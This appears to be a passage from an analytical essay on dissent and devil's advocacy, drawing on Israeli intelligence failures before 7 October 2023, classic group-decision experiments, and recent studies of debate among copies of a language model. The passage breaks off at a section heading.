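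In July 2022 the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, told senior commanders that such an invasion was the gravest threat their forces faced. But most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall took it as a guide to the kind of force Hamas hoped to build. The Operations Directorate discussed it twice that year. In November, Southern Command devoted one page of a document of about 60 pages to a large attack above ground, which it called a "raid".

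Their interpretation had some basis, because armies write many plans they never use. Even the plan's author, the Hamas commander Raad Saad, reportedly opposed carrying it out. He expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down, and his superiors removed him from his post. Israeli analysts who thought the attack would be ruinous for Hamas reasoned much as he did, but they wrongly assumed that Hamas's leaders would agree.

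Two omissions made the plan easier to dismiss. Some of the officers who reviewed it did not know about the 2018 version and took the plan for a new idea. A plan that Hamas had revised for years deserved more attention than a new one, and Ynet's sources think Southern Command might have asked for more troops if it had known about the earlier version. Also, nobody told analysts to identify the steps Hamas would have to take before carrying out the plan and to watch for them. According to the army's later reconstruction, reported by Israel365 News, Hamas decided in April 2022 to launch such an attack and was 85% ready by that September.

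### The sergeant and the observers

Some of those steps were visible from the border. In July 2023 a sergeant known publicly only as V, who served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Aman, reported that battalions of Hamas's elite force were training twice a week, apparently to seize kibbutzim. She wrote, "This is a plan designed to start a war." A lieutenant colonel, who according to All Israel News was the Gaza Division's senior intelligence officer, called the scenario "completely imaginary". He wanted to separate what Hamas was doing for show from what was realistic. Several of V's colleagues agreed with her, and shortly before the attack she wrote again that the plan was no longer only on paper.

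The army's border observers, mostly young women conscripts who monitored cameras along the fence, also saw rehearsals. They reported attacks on mock-ups of a tank and kibbutzim, daily drone flights, and people who came to the fence with maps and dug holes. One observer was told these people were farmers. A commander threatened another observer with a court-martial if she went on talking "nonsense".

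Hanauer and Connell think officers ignored the observers partly because the observers were junior and female. That seems likely, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because officers also dismissed warnings from more senior analysts. In early September, mid-ranking analysts told commanders in the south that Hamas was willing to escalate. Southern Command's top intelligence officer replied, "It's not going to happen."

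Two warnings came from outside the army. A Shin Bet informant in Gaza said that Hamas would attack in the week after Yom Kippur, which fell in late September. His managers decided that if an attack were close, they would receive more intelligence about it. Egyptian officials said they had warned Netanyahu that something big was coming. Netanyahu denied receiving such a warning.

### The last night

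About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would give their phones better reception inside Israel. At about 1:30 a.m. the Shin Bet and Southern Command alerted Halevi's office, and at 3:30 a.m. his staff woke him. He ordered Aman to review its information and to question the assumption that Hamas did not want war. But Hamas had activated such cards during earlier exercises, and the commanders concluded that this was probably another exercise.

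They did take some precautions. JNS's *IDF embroiled in investigating itself in the wake of Oct. 7* reports that at about 4:45 a.m. the air force received orders to send one more drone to Gaza at once and two attack helicopters by 8 a.m. The rocket fire began at 6:29, before the helicopters were due.

The commanders should have asked whether an attack was likely enough to justify waking the troops, but they seem to have asked whether it was likely. Calling up the reserves in 1973 would have been expensive, whereas alerting the few battalions already on the border in 2023 would have meant a night without sleep, so even a small chance of an attack justified it. Press reports say that commanders feared Hamas would notice the alert, which was a real drawback but a small one compared with the risk. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, who led one of the first battalions to respond, said that he would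 have needed only an hour's warning to prepare.

| Evidence | Who is reported to have had it | Who is reported not to have had it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack plan, 2018 version | Netanyahu and military intelligence | Some senior officers who later reviewed the 2022 version |
| Jericho Wall, 2022 | The heads of Aman and Southern Command | Halevi, who learned of it about two weeks into the war |
| V's reports, July to early October 2023 | Her colleagues and several senior intelligence officers | The top command |
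| Observers' reports, 2023 | Their superiors | The authors of Aman's broader assessments |
| Shin Bet informant, September 2023 | His managers | Those above them |
| SIM cards, 7 October | The Shin Bet, Southern Command, Aman and Halevi | The air force |

The entry for Halevi depends on his own account and is surprising, because he had earlier run both Aman and Southern Command and was deputy chief of staff when Aman obtained the plan.

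### What the devil's advocate warned of

The department's head, whom the press has not named, described his warnings in a letter dated 3 December 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises a report on the letter by Channel 12, an Israeli broadcaster. The department's head said he had written two notes, on 21 and 26 September, which went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He also made his case at an intelligence conference on 26 September, and the next day at a weekly debate before Aman's director, Aharon Haliva.

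He challenged the basic premise that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. He argued that Hamas saw both developments as changing its strategic situation and would soon start a confrontation.

A confrontation could have meant much less than what happened. The headline of Channel 12's own report, in Hanauer and Connell's translation, was that he had imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". The published extracts do not mention a mass invasion, the capture of army bases, a date or Jericho Wall. He was right that Hamas would act soon, and he gave a plausible reason. A minister who fully believed him would have had no grounds to expect Hamas to overrun the whole Gaza Division, but might well have strengthened the border. By one count that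 Hanauer and Connell cite, the army had 35 battalions in the West Bank on 7 October and three at the Gaza border.

The man who wrote the letter had an obvious interest in having been right, and he wrote it after the attack. But he gave exact dates and said that his notes had gone to many people, any of whom could have contradicted him.

His readers also had reasons to discount him, because they expected him to dispute the official view and general warnings were common that year. Aman had reported to Netanyahu that Israel's enemies saw the summer of 2023 as a historic weak point for Israel because of its internal conflict over the courts. Amit Saar, the head of Aman's research division, says he had drafted another such warning about Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas and planned to send it after the holiday.

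By then the department was tiny. Hanauer and Connell describe it as one civilian and a few reservists, while All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*, citing Army Radio, reports that it had two officers. Its authority extended only to the assessments of Aman's research division. V worked in Unit 8200 and the observers reported to field units, so the strongest evidence came from outside the department's remit. It is not known whether its head had seen any of that evidence. His account of his warnings relies on Saudi diplomacy and does not mention six Hamas battalions drilling every week, which is an odd omission if he had.

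### The red teams that agreed

In the weeks before the attack, the army also created red teams. They first examined the mass protests at the border fence, which Hamas was using as cover for planting explosives. They then had to re-examine whether Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. At the end of September, Ynet reports, they largely endorsed the official view that Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, was behaving pragmatically and did not want to escalate. Their remaining conclusions were due in November.

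The teams' agreement made the situation more dangerous, because commanders could now reasonably think that people appointed to attack the premise had tried and failed. That failure was weak evidence for the premise if the teams' members had learned about Hamas from the same assessments as everyone else.

At almost the same time, a department of two or three people whose permanent job was to oppose the official view reached the opposite conclusion. This is only slight evidence for having a permanent devil's advocate, because the department was supposed to disagree.

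### What the inquiries found

The army published its first overall findings on 27 February 2025. It said it had not been "prepared for a large-scale surprise attack", according to FDD's *‘IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians’* (2025). The Center for Israel Education's summary (2025) lists a lack of critical internal review of estimates among the faults the army identified. The prime minister's office said the army had not given him the findings.

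Halevi resigned, and his successor, Eyal Zamir, asked a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman to review the army's investigations of the attack. Fabian's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel on Hamas attack* reports that the panel judged many of them inadequate and noted that none had examined the handling of Jericho Wall. In its November 2025 report, quoted in TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*, the panel said that army units had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack. Zamir then dismissed several senior officers.

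He also appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate the handling of Jericho Wall and gave him two months. Numa was still investigating in July 2026. According to preliminary findings reported by the Israeli broadcaster Kan, the belief in deterrence lasted through the terms of three chiefs of staff, and Israel had the information but misinterpreted it. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* quotes Numa as saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas."

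None of these inquiries could examine the politicians. Netanyahu's government refused to appoint a state commission like the one after the 1973 war, arguing that a panel chosen by the president of the Supreme Court would be biased against it. Before the October 2026 election, it also failed to pass a law creating a different kind of commission. According to JNS's *Oct. 7 was ‘preventable failure,’ but there was ‘absolutely no betrayal’*, the High Court has given the government until 15 January 2027 to say how it intends to investigate. Until someone investigates the politicians, the public record will probably exaggerate the army's share of the blame, because only the army has been investigated at length.

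### Premise, suppression, collection or politics

Hanauer and Connell mostly blame leaders who ignored correct warnings from below. Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 war, emphasises how few people dissented before the 2023 attack. In Ynet's *50 years and one day* he says that many people inside Aman warned of war in 1973 and its director ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Testimony to Numa's panel supports him. It identified only two or three junior non-commissioned officers who insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan, while the dissenters in 1973 had included the head of Aman's Syrian branch.

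The two accounts are compatible, because officers who were sure that Hamas was deterred naturally regarded V's reports as imaginary. But they suggest different remedies. If suppression was the main problem, a protected channel to the top should have solved it. The devil's advocate had such a channel and used it four times, yet the belief that Hamas was deterred persisted. That favours Bar-Joseph's explanation, though the test was imperfect because the devil's advocate seems to have lacked the best evidence, which was held by a sergeant without access to the leaders. Nobody knows how Halevi would have reacted to a single paper that combined the captured plan, the drills and a reason for Hamas to act that autumn. Hanauer and Connell doubt that even a much larger department would have persuaded him.

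Neglect of intelligence collection is a weaker explanation for the failure as a whole, because both Turgeman's and Numa's panels concluded that Israel already had enough information to see the danger. Israel did neglect collection, however. Unit 8200 cut its coverage of Gaza in 2021, stopped working on it at night and at weekends, and later gave up listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies. Aman closed the unit that read Arabic social media. The Gaza Division had only three people studying Hamas's ground forces.

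The cuts did more harm by making the premise look safer than it was. The Shin Bet managers who set aside their informant's report expected a real attack to produce further reports. Suppose good coverage has an 80% chance of picking up clear signs of a coming attack, and picks up none when no attack is coming. Silence then lowers the odds of an attack by 80%. If cuts reduce the chance of detection to 30%, silence lowers the odds by only 30%, and anyone who still treats it as strong reassurance will be far too confident. Ministers made the same mistake in 1973, when they believed Ze'ira's listening devices were switched on.

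Politics helps explain why the premise appealed to Israel's leaders. Netanyahu's governments let Qatari money into Gaza, and in 2019 he reportedly told members of his party that strengthening Hamas would help prevent a Palestinian state. This policy looked safe if Hamas preferred governing to fighting. The premise also suited his coalition, which depended on parties that wanted troops to protect settlers in the West Bank. Yet Michael Milshtein, a former head of Aman's Palestinian department, says that politicians across the political spectrum believed the premise, as did the army and the Shin Bet. Political interest may have discouraged leaders from questioning the premise, but it does not explain why a lieutenant colonel in the Gaza Division dismissed the idea of an attack as imaginary.

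### A larger department

Aman has since decided to enlarge the devil's advocate department. All Israel News, citing Army Radio, reported that the department's head would become a brigadier general, equal in standing to Aman's other senior officers, and that its authority would extend to all of Aman's units. Aman is also expanding training in Arabic and Islam, recruiting more human sources and reopening its open-source unit.

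The wider authority is probably the most useful of these changes, because it lets the department challenge Unit 8200 as well as the research division. The higher rank may get its head into meetings like the one at 4 a.m. on 7 October. But his predecessor's papers had already reached the leaders, and none of the reported changes requires anyone to answer such papers. The reform also does little for officers outside the department. The Jerusalem Post's *The seven key takeaways of changing over IDF intelligence chief* points out that even when commanders ask for disagreement, everyone can see that the army promotes those who get along best with their superiors.

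## Experiments on devil's advocates and real dissenters

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied dissent by giving many groups, mostly of students, the same small problem and changing one thing about the dissenter. Nobody can do this with historical cases, for example by rerunning September 2023 with a larger devil's advocate department or April 1961 with Schlesinger speaking his mind in the Cabinet Room. The experiments show that a single objector can free other people to disagree, but they also give reasons to doubt that an appointed objector does this as well as a sincere one.

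### One ally against the majority

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reported the best-known experiments on conformity. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud, one after another, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were the experimenter's accomplices. On 12 of the 18 trials, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer, and the real subject had to give his own after hearing most of theirs.

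People judging the lines without group pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer on 36.8% of the critical trials. About a quarter of them never gave in, while some gave in nearly every time. Subjects made errors 3.6% of the time when facing one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. Adding more opponents, up to fifteen, made little further difference.

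Unanimity mattered much more than the size of the majority. When one other person gave the correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Their errors still fell to 9% when Asch told the one dissenting accomplice to choose a line further from the truth than the majority's.

This is encouraging for devil's advocates, who will often be wrong. But Asch's subjects didn't know that the dissenter was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when everybody knows. The effect also depended on the dissenter persisting. In one version he answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and the subjects' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less if the dissenter left for an appointment instead. An adviser who argues against a plan and then votes for it is acting like the dissenter who joined the majority.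 Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, warns that appointed advocates often fail to press their case because they have little to gain from winning it.

Senator Fulbright's objection to the Bay of Pigs landing did not embolden others to object. This may be because Kennedy's advisers were guessing about Cuba, whereas Asch's subjects could see the right answer and needed only an ally to say it.

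The basic result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people at the University of Bern, put each in a row with five accomplices, and got an error rate of 33%. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced it to 25%. They also asked five political questions. Asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects said yes when the accomplices said yes, and 29% said yes when the accomplices said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. An older meta-analysis they cite found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications of the line task, somewhat below Asch's.

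Many retellings of Asch's experiments leave out the two thirds of answers in which a lone student contradicted everyone else in the room. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* treats Asch's work as strong evidence that people are willing to dissent. That's a fair reading, but an intelligence service may have only one person who has noticed the problem, and it can't count on that person being like the quarter of students who never yielded.

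### Compliance and acceptance

A subject who repeats the majority's wrong answer may be complying, saying it in public while privately disagreeing, or he may have accepted it and now believe it. Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards and found both. Some had quickly concluded, "I am wrong, they are right." Others went along so as "not to spoil your results". Many suspected that the majority was blindly following the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but joined them anyway. A few of those who held out thought the majority was right but felt obliged to report what they saw.

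Asch found that conformity fell significantly when the subject wrote his answer down while the others still spoke, as *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall* recounts. At least part of the yielding must therefore have been compliance, because writing kept the others from hearing the subject's answer but did not change what he had seen or heard.

Accepting the majority's answer can be reasonable. If six people who are each right 99% of the time independently contradict you, you are probably the one who is wrong. Asch's subjects mistakenly assumed that the others were answering independently. His accomplices were all following one script, so their errors were perfectly correlated and their answers together were no more evidence than one person's.

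McCauley used the same distinction between compliance and acceptance when he reanalysed Janis's cases. A leader can easily reduce compliance by collecting written answers before anyone speaks. If Leon Panetta's staff answered aloud in turn when he polled them about bin Laden's compound, as in Asch's procedure, it would have been safer to have everyone write down a number first. Written answers don't reduce acceptance, because people who believe the error will write it down too.

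### Hidden profiles

In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus studied groups in which no member could identify the best option alone, unlike Asch's subjects, who could see the right answer for themselves. In this arrangement, called a hidden profile, each member's own facts favour a worse option, and the group can find the best one only by pooling facts that individual members hold alone.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, constructed an example in which a committee of three must choose an airline pilot from four candidates. There are ten facts about each candidate, all of roughly equal weight. Every member learns all the good points of candidates A, B and D but only two of each one's six bad points, and each member gets a different two. Everyone learns all of candidate C's bad points and one good one, and each member gets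 a different two of his remaining six good points.

| Candidate | What each member sees | What the group knows in total |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
| A, B or D | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Among the 71 students who received all the facts, 87% chose C, compared with 11% of the 83 who received only one member's share. If each of three members independently had an 11% chance of preferring C, a majority vote would choose it only about 3% of the time.

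So the group has to talk, but facts that everyone already knows are more likely to come up. If each of three members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 40% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support their own preference. Sometimes they skip the facts altogether, as did one group in the 2006 experiment that found all three members preferred the same candidate and chose him.

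In Stasser and Titus's original experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts formed a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups. *Quality of group decisions by board members* cites this meta-analysis as evidence that groups often fail to share information that only one member has, and attributes the failure to groups' tendency to stick with whatever most members preferred beforehand.

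Israel's evidence about Hamas in September 2023 was similarly scattered, but the students had an easier task. The experimenters told them that each member knew something the others didn't and that one candidate was clearly the best. Analysts aren't told such things, and secrecy rules may forbid them from sharing what they know with each other.

Stasser and Titus also expected disagreement to help, because people who disagree have to explain themselves. In some groups, they gave half the members facts favouring one wrong option and the other half facts favouring a different wrong option. Only 12% of these groups found the right answer, compared with 24% of groups whose members all received facts favouring the same wrong option.

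Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's team tested the idea again with 135 groups of students. They first asked each student which candidate they preferred, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, but nobody prefers the right one | 46 | 26% |
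| Members disagree, and one prefers the right one | 42 | 62% |
| No hidden profile: everyone has all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the facts, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups without disagreement. Accuracy was almost the same whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

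The rise from 7% to 26% is the more interesting result, because it suggests that a dissenter who is wrong can still help a group find the right answer. But the rise only just reached statistical significance, and it conflicts with the 1985 experiment. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, only 5% of groups with a dissenting minority found the answer. There is stronger evidence that having someone who already favours the right option helps. A critic who happens to defend the correct alternative may therefore help much more than one who only finds fault with the group's choice.

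### Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

The dissenters in these hidden profile experiments were sincere, but management researchers have tested assigned dissent by comparing three ways of running a meeting. In devil's advocacy, a member or subgroup criticises the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also present a counterplan based on opposing assumptions. In the consensus approach, nobody has a special role, and members discuss the problem until they can all accept a solution.

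David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in a 1986 laboratory study. The two conflict-based methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

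Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed ambitious middle managers over time, and the conflict methods again led to better decisions. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. Groups using either conflict method did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of this research found that people make better judgements with a devil's advocate than without one.

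Researchers disagree about which conflict method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups, reversing the 1986 result, but took longer over their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a business simulation, and dialectical inquiry did better on long-term planning and satisfaction. It seems safer to conclude that organised opposition is better than none than to recommend one form of it.

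These comparisons have two weaknesses as evidence for intelligence services. A business plan has no correct answer to check it against, so a high quality rating does not mean the plan would have worked. The benefit may also come from the procedure rather than the dissent, as Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's team point out, because having to criticise a plan step by step also makes a group's discussion more orderly.

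*Uncovering hidden profiles* avoids the first problem by testing devil's advocacy on a task with a best answer. Groups with a devil's advocate chose better than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. According to the paper, the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, meaning that the members' own facts mislead them more. An intelligence service would need devil's advocacy most in those cases.

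### Whether the dissenter means it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks an appointed devil's advocate is a poor substitute for a real dissenter. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes how the Catholic Church, which created the role, later replaced it. From 1587 a devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood. The Church abolished the traditional position in 1983, and when it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that hearing him still helped it scrutinize the evidence better, though a single case can't show that.

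She and her colleagues tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer, but the messages each participant received were scripted. Participants all favoured low compensation, under $150,000, and two of the scripted members agreed with them. The third scripted member also agreed in one version of the experiment. In another, that member sincerely argued for a high award, and in a third, the member made the same argument because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

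Participants who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position, and the advocate had apparently helped them convince themselves that they were right.

For the second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) used a management problem and three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants did not know what the first kind believed, but they knew that the second disagreed with her own arguments and that the third believed hers. After eight rounds of discussion, the participants wrote down as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced authentic dissent produced more and better solutions. Results did not differ significantly among the three kinds of advocate.

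The result for the third kind of devil's advocate is the hardest to explain. She believed what she was saying, everyone knew it, and she used the same words as the sincere dissenter. The only difference was that someone had asked her to say them. Her listeners knew her real opinion, so the explanation can't be that her objection carried no information. Nemeth suggests that people respond to the courage of an uninvited dissenter, and that they engage less with someone playing a part because they can't hope to change her mind. Both explanations are plausible, but Nemeth proposed them after seeing the results.

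Neither experiment measured whether anyone reached a correct decision. There is no correct award for pain and suffering, and a long list of original solutions is useful only if the group then picks a good one. Using the same script for everyone was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the role, but it prevented Nemeth's advocates from doing things a good devil's advocate can do. Unlike Israel's department, they could not research the question or answer replies.

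Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. In some three-person groups, everyone already favoured the same option, while other groups had a majority and a minority. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how strongly each group preferred information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than devil's advocacy did. Confidence partly explained the difference, since people who are sure of their choice have less reason to look for evidence against it.

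Devil's advocacy still reduced biased searching, though less than genuine dissent did, according to Frey and Schulz-Hardt's (2001) summary of their research. This makes it useful when nobody in the group disagrees, because a leader can appoint an advocate quickly but cannot order genuine dissent. The leader could also bring in people with different knowledge, as *Creating contrarian teams* recommends. The naval and northern intelligence officers who foresaw war in 1973 happened to have such knowledge.

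Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Three-person groups made a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. The tendency fell in groups that had both real disagreement at the outset and a devil's advocate. The formal role may have kept the disagreement going after politeness would have ended it.

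Balanced thinking, a fair search for information and an accurate answer do not guarantee one another. A team could read equally about both sides of the aluminium tubes debate and still choose the wrong one. None of these experiments compared sincere and assigned dissent on a problem with a known right answer, which is the comparison an intelligence service would most want.

### From students to analysts

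In Nemeth's experiments the dissenter always spoke, because she was an accomplice with a script and would never see the others again. Analysts have careers to protect, so they may keep quiet. In 2023 a commander threatened one of Israel's border observers with a court-martial for her warnings. Appointing an official devil's advocate may make objections less persuasive but much more likely to be voiced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere objection would correct a bad decision 30% of the time and an assigned one only 10%. If sincere doubters speak one time in five, they correct 6% of bad decisions, while an advocate who always speaks corrects 10%. So an experiment that compares only objections already voiced cannot settle whether to create the post.

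When more depends on the answer, people may conform less on easy questions but more on hard ones. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment in which 90 people tried to identify figures they had seen, alongside two accomplices who gave wrong answers. Offering a $20 prize to the best performers cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, and studies of payment contradict one another. Still, people who badly want to be right may rely on others when they cannot tell for themselves. Because most intelligence questions are hard, high stakes may not make professionals conform less.

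Colleagues also differ from strangers, and Franzen and Mader say they do not know whether friends would press one another harder to conform or find it easier to disagree. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 study in which political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. The result gives some support to Janis's idea that belonging matters, though that idea has fared badly in most tests of his theory. It also suggests that experiments on strangers may understate the pressure inside a close team.

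An appointed critic also becomes easier to discount over time. The students in Nemeth's experiments discounted a devil's advocate they met only once, for less than an hour, and readers of the CIA's Red Cell had years to get used to it.

An objection may persuade people without changing the group's decision. In two experiments using a murder mystery, some groups believed that the dissenting minority were experts. Majority members in those groups made more accurate private judgements after the discussion, but the groups' public decisions were no more accurate. A leader who asks for opinions only during the meeting would miss that change, so asking again afterwards, in writing, is worthwhile.

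## Debate among copies of one language model

Many experiments on dissent now use language models in place of students. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers can therefore form a group from several copies of one model, called agents, and read everything the agents write to one another. They can also replay a discussion with one detail changed, or ask an agent for a second answer that the others won't see.

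Copies of one language model all had the same training, so a team made up only of them is an extreme version of an intelligence service whose analysts all read the same reports. If training left the model with a wrong premise, every copy starts with it.

### Debating and voting

The usual procedure for making agents discuss a question is multi-agent debate:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
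2. Each agent gets the question again, along with the other agents' answers and usually their reasoning, and answers a second time.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three.
4. The team's answer is whichever one most agents give in the last round.

Five agents debating a question often do better than one, but that doesn't show that the debate helped. Choosing the most common of their first answers also beats relying on a single agent if their errors are partly independent, and it takes much less computation than a discussion.

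In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects by comparing debate with an immediate vote. Teams of five copies answered seven sets of questions, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine.

| Average share of correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five agents, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
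| Five agents, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did best with both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. Debates in which one central agent combined the others' answers did worse than a single agent working alone.

For the Qwen model, though, the gap comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and a two-round debate only 76%. On the other six sets combined, debate and voting scored about the same. With Llama, voting beat debate on five of the seven sets. When Choi and colleagues tested a larger Qwen model on school mathematics, one agent got 75.7% right, a two-round debate 94.0% and a vote 94.3%. It is therefore safer to conclude that voting supplied nearly all of the benefit than that debate does harm.

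The result may not hold for teams of different models. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different models were more accurate when they debated before voting, although they unanimously chose a wrong answer on 23.9% of the questions they had first disagreed on.

### Why the expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a mathematical model of an agent. The agent has a weight for each possible answer, and it gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. They call this share the agent's belief, which here means only a tendency to give the answer. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

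Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer. On average, they will give 3 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Adding these counts to each agent's weights brings them to 6 and 4 on average, so the average belief is still 0.6.

The same thing happens with any starting weights. If the total weight is S and the belief is p, the right answer has weight Sp. A round with n answers adds np to that weight on average and n to the total, so the expected new belief is

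(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but does not grow on average.

Beliefs do change within individual debates. If all five agents happen to answer correctly, their weights become 8 and 2 and their belief in the correct answer rises to 0.8, but if all five answer wrongly, it falls to 0.3.

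Voting is different because it combines separate chances of being right. If the five agents vote immediately, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens 68% of the time. If they debate for one round before voting, the majority is right 67% of the time, averaged over every possible set of first answers. The debate slightly lowers accuracy because all five agents have read the same answers and moved in the same direction, so their errors have become correlated.

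A vote also magnifies a shared error. If the weights were 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, each agent would be right 40% of the time, but the majority would be right only 32% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough team will almost certainly vote for the right answer when it is the model's most likely one. The same mathematics applies when the most likely answer is wrong, so a large enough team will then almost certainly choose the error.

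The proof depends heavily on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore arguments. An agent that could tell a sound argument from a bad one would be swayed more by right answers than by wrong ones, so its expected belief in the right answer would rise. But the assumption fits the small models tested, whose average individual accuracy hardly changed from round to round.

To test how much a bias towards the truth could help, the researchers used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. With five rounds of debate, this raised the average accuracy of the team of Qwen agents from about 71% to 83%. Nobody has the answer key in practice, so the researchers also tried telling agents to keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This made the agents more conformist but the debate more accurate, because the first majority was usually a better guide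 than the discussion that followed. Average accuracy was still slightly below that of a plain vote.

Giving copies different roles had mixed effects. A team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" answered 84.2% of medical questions correctly after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by voting. On school mathematics, a team with a "lawyer" and an "economist" scored 80.3% by debating and 93.7% by voting.

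### Right answers that a team throws away

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (May 2026) looked more closely at how debates go wrong. They gave hard problems in mathematics, science and logic to teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. The agents answered alone and then revised their answers twice.

The study compared debate with two controls. In the first, each agent revised its own answer without seeing anyone else's. In the second, each agent read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether any change came from what the peers said or just from a longer prompt.

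Debate was never more accurate than solitary revision, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Much of that token use comes from agents reading each other's answers. When ten agents each read the other nine, a round involves 90 readings, and with twenty agents it would involve 380.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways in which the teams failed, and give the worst figure they found for each:

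- Agents adopted the most common answer, at a rate of up to 85.5%.
- Reading peers' reasoning led agents to abandon answers that had been right, at a rate of up to 70.0%.
- The final vote rejected a right answer that some agent had produced, on up to 32.3% of problems.

Conformity was already high when each agent read only two others, and it increased when the first answers were more varied.

The figure for rejected right answers probably overstates what the teams knew. If ten agents guess at random on a question with four options, there is a 94% chance that at least one picks the right answer, even though none of them knows it. The experimenters also cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which could make a good argument hard to follow.

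### Separating persuasion from conformity

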